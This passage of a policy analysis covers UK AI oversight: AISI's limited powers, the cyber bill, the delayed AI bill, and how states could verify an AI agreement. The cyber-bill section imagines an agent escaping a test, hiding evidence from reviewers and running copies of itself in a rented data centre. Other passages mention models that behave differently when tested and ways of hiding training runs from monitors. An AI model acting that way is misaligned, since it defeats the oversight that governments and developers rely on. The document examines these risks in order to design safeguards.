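AISI is well resourced for a body of its kind. In 2025 it reported funding of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, and with recruiting skilled people into government for less than companies pay. Other national institutes use Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) describes AISI as a source of international standing "that capital cannot buy".

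AISI has no statutory powers, so it cannot demand a model or a document or order a delay. Companies' cooperation was uneven from the start. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* in 2024 that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release, and that the Commons science committee wanted the next government to name any developers that had refused.

This September, the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who draw on Politico. AISI got its access back after 17 days. Those 17 days seem to be counted from Politico's report on 24 September to The Telegraph's on 11 October. The Financial Times had reported more than two weeks before Politico that Anthropic was withholding a model, so AISI may have waited longer for that one.

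The usual case for a voluntary system is that companies share more with a friendly institute than with a regulator. That may well be true, but the episode weakens the case because American companies were not entirely free to cooperate in September. A British power to demand models would not have fully solved this problem. If the White House had asked a company not to comply with a British order, the company would probably have followed the White House, and perhaps delayed its British release. Such a power would work best as a condition of selling in Britain, and then only for models that a company wants to sell there.

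On 12 October, the day after The Telegraph's report, the AI minister, Narayan, gave a speech at Imperial College London. The government published it as *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). In *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Woollacott (2026) quoted him calling frontier AI a question of national security and of "democratic power", and asked whether his pledges went far enough.

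Eleven days later, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether AISI was still fit for purpose. Her report for The House, Parliament's magazine, described an institute that keeps Britain in touch with American and Chinese progress but treads "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. AISI may annoy the companies whose models it needs if it publicly supports compulsory testing, but people may take its silence as approval of the present system.

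Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should depend less on early access. They want it to support a British industry of private evaluators, with Inspect as the common tool, and to help set the requirements that those firms must meet to test AI in critical infrastructure. The national accreditation service could then certify the firms. They also want AISI to do more research on neglected problems, such as how to identify AI agents and trace what they do. They acknowledge that these changes would take AISI beyond its remit as a research body, and they warn against overstretching its technical staff.

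These are useful, and AISI could do many of them whatever the White House wanted, but they don't replace testing before release. A certified private evaluator has no more right to see an unreleased model than AISI has, so unless the law changes, the company would still decide who gets access.

Parliament could give the missing powers to AISI or to another body. The Joint Committee on Human Rights prefers a new independent body that could set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. With a separate regulator, developers' engineers could keep talking frankly to AISI's researchers, which they might not do if AISI could fine their employer. But the regulator would need access to AISI's expertise, because too few people have these skills to staff two rival institutions.

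### Why the cyber bill does not fill the gap

The government has one relevant bill before Parliament, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers introduced in November 2025. It would update rules from 2018 for the computer systems behind essential services. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the bill would extend the rules to data centres and managed IT providers (firms that run other organisations' computer systems), require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and toughen fines for those that cut corners. A fuller report would be due within 72 hours.

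The bill excludes government services, so it would not have covered the Department for Work and Pensions when hackers attacked it in November. Ministers plan an amendment, but it would commit them only to reviewing that gap.

The bill protects services from attack. It puts duties on whoever runs the service, and those duties don't concern whether an AI model obeys its developer. Suppose an agent escapes from a test at an American company:

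- If it only hides evidence from the company's own reviewers, nobody has to tell the British government.
- If it breaks into a British hospital's network, the hospital may have to report within 24 hours. The developer does not, even if it found out first.
- If it rents space in a British data centre and runs a copy of itself there, the operator sees a paying customer whose work disrupts nothing, and probably has nothing to report.

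The first and third cases are closest to what Burnham fears. The bill could cover an AI company that ran a large data centre in Britain, but only as a data centre operator. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the bill contains mechanisms for adding requirements later, and that Burnham acknowledged it does not fully deal with the wider challenges of AI. Ministers might be able to use those mechanisms to protect model weights from theft, but they would have to interpret them very broadly to cover recursive self-improvement.

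### The money and the Cabinet committee

The Budget allocated £500 million to testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. No 10 did not say in its release how the £500 million will be divided or how many years it covers, so the release does not show how much AISI will get. A tenth would be £50 million, about three-quarters of AISI's annual funding in 2025. Schools, hospitals and councils could easily absorb most of the rest. Burnham has also offered AISI's help to other governments and to companies, which will take up staff time.

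No 10 has announced little about the new AI Cabinet Committee beyond its one-line remit and Burnham's role as chair. It named no other members on 30 November, though Narayan will presumably be one. A Cabinet committee's decisions bind ministers as the full Cabinet's do, which could be valuable because responsibility for AI is spread across departments. Burnham's government abolished the science and technology department in July. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reports that peers questioned the change at once. Narayan now works for both the Cabinet Office and the enlarged business department.

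The committee can settle arguments between departments that want growth and those that worry about security, but it has no power over companies. Its most important decision may be whether Britain needs an AI bill.

### The bill that Labour promised

Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the government's plans for new laws, repeated the aim more cautiously and did not include a bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he would legislate within a year to make companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and to give AISI more independence from ministers, but he did not. Newspapers reported early in 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill partly to align with the new Trump administration.

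Peers from other parties noticed the delay. On 4 June this year Lord Holmes, a Conservative, opened a Lords debate on the case for a cross-sector bill. Westminster Brief reports that he attacked a "wait-and-see, voluntary, partial, piecemeal approach" and cited the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that has called the government's approach chronically insufficient.

The most detailed demand came on 14 September, in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee, which has Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and independent members, found the existing law "patchy and confused". It thought developers were far too free to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often weaker and less able to spot the risks. Most of its examples were of harm already happening: deepfake sexual images,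 profiling of prisoners that affects ethnic minorities most, software that flags workers for discipline without good cause, and facial recognition in public places.

The committee wants a bill that sorts AI systems by risk. Low-risk systems would face light duties, some high-risk ones would need prior approval, and Parliament would ban uses incompatible with human rights. Everyone in the supply chain, including developers, would have to take reasonable care to prevent unacceptable harm. The committee also concluded that merely having a "human in the loop" does not amount to meaningful human involvement, which bears directly on Burnham's first guardrail.

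The government's reply was due on 14 November and came on the 20th. Business Quarter reports that ministers stressed the continuing role of specialist regulators, and that they have set no timetable for an AI bill. Ten days later Burnham called for urgent international guardrails.

More than 70 MPs and peers had already asked Burnham in September to back a more radical proposal, a ban on superintelligence put forward by Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs the human rights committee. The government replied that this was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. That reply may suggest a more final position than Narayan took that month, when he told Byrne that every option was open. Narayan also denied having written to Cabinet colleagues about AI regulation the week before, and instead sent Byrne an article he had published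 in The Times.

Much of the criticism that appeared around the time of Burnham's statement predates it. In Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published online on 1 December, campaigners complain that the government had not answered the human rights committee. But they dated the letter 17 November, three days before the government answered, so they were not responding to that answer or to the speech. Their demands still stand. They want an AI bill, an independent regulator, and ratification of the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, a binding treaty that Britain signed in September 2024. The opposition parties' best-known interventions, such as Ed Davey's question in September, also predate Burnham's statement.

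Britain has signed the convention but not ratified it. This is awkward for Burnham, because other countries will probably ask about it when Britain seeks a new agreement.

### Should Britain wait for Manchester?

The case for waiting begins with the number of rules companies already face. Frontier developers must follow different definitions and deadlines in California and Europe, and New York's take effect in January. A British law would add another set, which Parliament might have to rewrite after the Manchester summit. Executives from Meta and Microsoft told the human rights committee in February that they would welcome more harmonised rules, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. They have an obvious interest in saying so, since global rules take years to agree, but conflicting rules are a real burden, especially for small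 firms. Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records a Lords debate in November 2024 in which a speaker supported mandatory safety tests for high-risk models but urged ministers not to shut out smaller companies or open-source developers.

Britain's weak position is another reason for caution. The business committee accepts that most leading models come from firms outside Britain's jurisdiction. Chatham House notes that the United States has temporarily limited access to some of its newest models, and that a technology deal with Britain is reportedly paused. Ministers may fear that a strict law would end their early access to models and annoy Trump when they need his consent at the G20.

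The argument for legislating starts from the fact that G20 declarations do not bind companies. Even if every leader signed the Manchester Compact, Britain would need a law to enforce it on developers. If ministers waited until after the November 2027 summit to introduce a bill, and it spent 19 months in Parliament, as the Online Safety Act did, it would become law in June 2029. This Parliament must end by 9 July 2029, so waiting for international principles could mean that Burnham's government never legislates.

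A British law would also give Burnham's diplomats evidence to show other governments, such as how many incidents companies reported, what the reports cost, and whether inspectors found anything the companies had missed. At present those governments can more easily learn these things from California, and Burnham has to explain why Britain recommends duties it has not tried. This argument for a British law is only moderately strong, because governments often sign agreements first and legislate afterwards, and a British act is unlikely to change Trump's mind.

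Burnham's answer also fits only part of what Parliament has asked for. Nobody expects G20 leaders to settle how British employers may use AI to discipline staff, so there is little reason to delay rules on that until the G20 summit in Manchester. The government's other argument, that specialist regulators can cope, is most plausible for these everyday uses, but it fails for models that companies use only internally, which no specialist regulator covers. The government is therefore leaving the danger Burnham calls most urgent to voluntary cooperation until at least the end of 2027.

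A short bill would avoid most of the objections to a comprehensive one. It could require frontier developers to report serious incidents, give AISI or a regulator the right to test models before they are sold in Britain, and protect employees who raise concerns. Ministers could copy California's definitions where they are good enough, and give themselves the power to change the details once the G20 has agreed on its own version. Companies that already report to California would have little extra work. The main risk is that Washington would object anyway, and the September episode suggests that it might.

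## Could states check that others keep the agreement?

Governments could probably detect a very large training run in another country, especially if that country let them install equipment there. They would find it much harder to tell whether people were still in charge of the research inside a company, which is what Burnham's principle is about. So far he does not appear to have proposed any way for one government to confirm that another, and the companies under it, are keeping an agreement.

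### Why a government might sign and then cheat

An agreement to hold back can tempt each country to cheat, and suspicion can make it fail even if nobody does. In the middle case of the earlier racing model, with a 15% risk of disaster if one country raced and 20% if both did, each country's choice depends on *r*, the probability it assigns to the other cheating. The expected loss is 25*r* from holding back and 5 + 15*r* from racing, so holding back is better only while *r* is below 50%. With slightly smaller risks of 11% and 16%, the limit drops to about 17%. A government could therefore accept everything in AISI's letter and still refuse to sign because it doesn't trust its rival. Verification helps by giving each country reason to think the other is less likely to cheat.

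Monitoring also has to detect cheating quickly. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading country and one six months behind. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so after two years it would need less than six months. The leader then has less time to notice and respond, so it needs more monitoring to feel safe. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out the agreement from the start. These numbers are illustrative. Burnham has not asked for a pause, but the same problem would affect any limit on how capable AI may become.

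### What outsiders could observe

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking what a country declares and searching for what it has left out. Both matter because a country that wants to cheat will choose the easier route. If, for example, inspectors would catch 90% of violations at declared sites but only 20% at hidden ones, the country would do better to build a hidden site, and extra inspections at declared sites would do little good.

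*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concluded that inspections could begin immediately but that most technical methods needed years of work. That is still broadly true.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Ready now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations of chips and their use | Contradictions with other evidence | Whatever a government leaves out | Yes |
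| Chip accounting | New chips that never reach a declared site | Smuggled chips and many older ones | Partly |
| Satellite images | Large data centres | Small or disguised sites, and what any site is computing | Yes |
| Power meters | Training at a known site | Hidden sites, and research by models already trained | No, tested only in simulation |
| Inspections | Missing or undeclared equipment | Activity between visits | Yes |
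| Secure records of computation | Work that doesn't match the declaration | Undeclared sites | No |
| Shared evaluations | Dangerous abilities, or unexplained progress | Hidden models, and models that behave differently in tests | Partly |
| Whistleblowers | Almost anything that staff know about | Projects with few staff, or very loyal ones | Yes |

Chips are the easiest ingredient of AI to count because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, and that three firms make the special memory they need. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre. Older chips are harder to trace. Researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million would remain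 unaccounted for after more work. Smuggling adds to the problem. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, which would be 100,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each.

Satellites can be used to look for data centres without anyone's permission. They detect them mainly by their cooling equipment, which is unusually large for the size of the building. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts (MW), enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip from 2022. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling much like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. The 10 MW figure comes from a single study, whose software found every larger data centre in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The figure applies only to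 sites that nobody is trying to hide. If a government is hiding them, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s going undetected.

Once inspectors know about a site, they might be able to use a power meter to check whether a model is being trained there. About once a second during training, the chips work hard together and then draw less power while they exchange results. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on the site's supply that detects this rhythm. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They also tried eight ways of hiding a run, and only very large variations in the amount of work per cycle defeated the detector. At its strongest, this method hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute readings, but a full day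 of readings still exposed at least 87% of such runs. In small training experiments, it also took roughly two to four times as much computing to get the same result when hiding a run this way. Nobody has tried the detector on a real data centre full of AI chips, and other work with a similar rhythm would set it off.

Inspectors could install the meters, count the chips and leave cameras behind. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable today, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. Secure records could cover the time between visits. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device on the data centre's outside connection that makes a time-stamped digital fingerprint of everything that goes in or out. The operator must later show that its declared work matches those fingerprints. To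 check this, inspectors may need to rerun some of the work on computers that both governments trust, and building such computers would be a big job.

Baker and colleagues describe a small pilot of shared evaluations, in which AISI, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined used security features in chips to run confidential safety tests. Such features could let a foreign government test a model without copying it or revealing its own test questions, but they expect that skilled attackers could break the present versions. The government would also need proof that the developer had handed over the right model. Astra's tendency to treat tasks as possible tests would be as much of a problem for foreign testers as for British ones.

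Relying on whistleblowers requires no new technology. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying the US securities regulator, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. The paper also suggests offering asylum to informants' families. Whistleblowers may be the best way to find a secret project that employs hundreds of people. They would be less useful if AI did most of the research, because fewer people would know about the project.

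### A training run of 10^26 operations

Take a run of 10^26 operations, California's threshold for a frontier model. An H100 delivers about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so the run takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds.

On 30,000 chips, that would take about 8.3 million seconds, or 96 days. The site would draw roughly 30 MW, three times the level at which satellite detection becomes reliable. Its owner would have to hide the cooling plant, the electricity supply and the purchase of the chips for over three months.

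Newer chips make the run much easier to hide. NVIDIA rates its current Rubin chip at 4 × 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and 17.5 × 10^15 in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but also suitable for training. NVIDIA lists 40,000 Rubin chips for a 100 MW site, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip. The table is based on the assumption that 40% of the rated speed is useful, about the same share as for the H100.

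| Chip | Time on 30,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in 96 days | Power for those chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 96 days | 30,000 | 30 MW |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 24 days | 7,500 | 19 MW |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 5.5 days | 1,700 | 4 MW |

Satellites can still detect the run if it uses 16-bit arithmetic, but with 8-bit arithmetic it needs well under 10 MW, and it would need 9 MW even if only 20% of the chips' rated speed were useful. So a rule covering every run of 10^26 operations would get harder to enforce with each generation of chips, even if nobody found a better way to train models.

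The most advanced models would be easier to detect, because they usually take far more computing than the legal minimum. A run of 10^27 operations would need ten times as many chips, about 17,000 Rubins drawing 43 MW even in 8-bit arithmetic. Governments could keep monitoring the most advanced models by raising the threshold as chips improved, though smaller runs would escape them. A cheat could also hide a large run by spreading it over several small sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of around 5,000 chips might train a model together, which is one reason they would rather track chips than look for buildings.

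### Control is harder to see than hardware

Suppose two companies own identical data centres and use the same models. Managers at the first company choose the experiments and approve every training run. At the second, AI agents do both, and managers read a weekly summary. Only the first company meets a strict version of Burnham's principle, but satellite images, chip inspections and power readings could be the same for both.

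Automated AI research also looks like ordinary use, because a trained model working out how to improve its successor does the same kind of computation as one helping a customer with a spreadsheet. Software could scan models' output and flag AI research, but such research is a frontier company's normal business, so inspectors would need to know who was directing it.

The research may not need many chips either. Scher cites an estimate that developers could have found about half of the new methods behind two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. No known technique would find every group of eight chips in the world. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually have to run large tests, which are easier to monitor. Scher proposes that inspectors review the code for training runs on monitored chips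 and look for unfamiliar methods. They might then catch the results of secret research even if they had missed the research.

A clear definition of what is forbidden would also help, but researchers doubt they can write one. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Participants were sceptical about red lines, and one worried that the more concrete a line was, the less it would have to do with the real danger.

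Negotiators could still turn three of the four parts of human control into duties that outsiders can check:

- **Stepping in.** Inspectors could order a halt without warning and time it. This would show that the off switch worked at that site, but not whether copies of the model were running elsewhere.
- **Noticing problems.** Inspectors could measure the company's catch rate for planted violations.
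- **Deciding what to build next.** A named person could have to sign an approval before any training run above an agreed size and lodge a time-stamped copy with the inspectors. If the power meter showed that training had begun before the signature, the company would have broken the rule.

The remaining part, that AI does what people want, has no reliable measure, so testers would have to rely on shared evaluations.

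Approvals are the best candidate for an international agreement because they are a duty about people that hardware can provide evidence for, though a signature does not prove that the signer understood what they approved. All three duties also require inspectors inside the company, so much of the verification would consist of the independent checks Burnham already wants. Foreign governments would also need some way to trust the inspectors. Experts from other signatories could, for example, join a random sample of visits.

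### Chemical and biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped sponsor and signed the treaty, then built the largest secret biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments were suspicious but had no right to inspect the laboratories. Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

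The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a permanent body of inspectors. They watched governments destroy their declared stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes in all, and confirmed in 2023 that the destruction was complete. They were less successful with undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared stocks, but international investigators later found that its forces had used sarin in 2017. Members can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which may not refuse, but Scher notes that no government has ever done so.

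The two differed in more than inspection. Many governments had already lost interest in chemical weapons, and biological laboratories are hard to inspect because the same equipment can make vaccines. This second difference is relevant to AI. A large training run, like a chemical stockpile, is big and countable. Automated research is closer to the biological case because it can be small and resembles legitimate work, so inspectors would probably have less success checking it.

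### Secrecy, cost and sovereignty

The strongest objection is probably that inspectors who could see enough to verify an agreement might also see enough to steal a model or learn how a company trains it. Anthropic has withheld evidence even from British MPs, so it is unlikely to want Chinese officials inspecting it. Baker and colleagues propose systems that process a lot of confidential information but release only a small result, such as "pass" or "fail". Until such systems are secure, governments could start with evidence that reveals less. Power readings don't reveal model weights, and a list of data centres is less sensitive than what happens inside them. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly told each other where their nuclear bases were.

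Cost is easier to deal with. Fully monitoring every AI chip would be expensive, but frontier training happens at a limited number of sites, and their owners spend billions of dollars on them. The American nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. A similar arrangement for the largest AI data centres would be affordable, although the inspecting body would compete with AISI and AI companies for scarce experts.

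Concerns about sovereignty may stop an agreement before any technical problem does. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments may refuse to admit inspectors to military data centres or secret research programmes. But if an agreement left out military sites, a government could move its most advanced work there. Trump also rejects international control of AI, though verification doesn't have to involve a new world body. The United States and China could inspect each other's data centres directly, as American and Soviet officials did with each other's weapons. A deal between the two countries would cover most of the world's AI computing power.

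Chinese and Western researchers have done some of the groundwork. On 24 November, they jointly published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a study of the possibilities and limits of cooperation between the two countries on verification. The US and Chinese governments have started with promises that nobody can check. In September, they promised talks that were due to begin by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, Trump and Xi agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

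### What a G20 text could do without verification

A Manchester Compact without verification could not persuade a distrustful government to give up a lead in AI. It could still include duties worth keeping whatever other countries do. Britain would benefit from learning about incidents at its own companies even if China concealed some of its own, and a working off switch protects the developer as well as everyone else. Members could enforce these duties through their own laws, without foreign inspectors.

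The text could also make later verification easier. Members could agree on what counts as a large training run and declare their biggest data centres in the same format. They could promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other independent monitoring, as American and Soviet leaders did in their nuclear treaties from 1972.

Governments could test the equipment before they need to rely on it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests starting with export controls, where remote video inspections and similar checks would be useful immediately and give governments practice for a wider agreement. Burnham could also ask a few G20 members to volunteer to put power meters on one data centre each and share the readings. That would begin to show whether the method works outside a simulation, and the volunteers would not have to give anyone access to a model.
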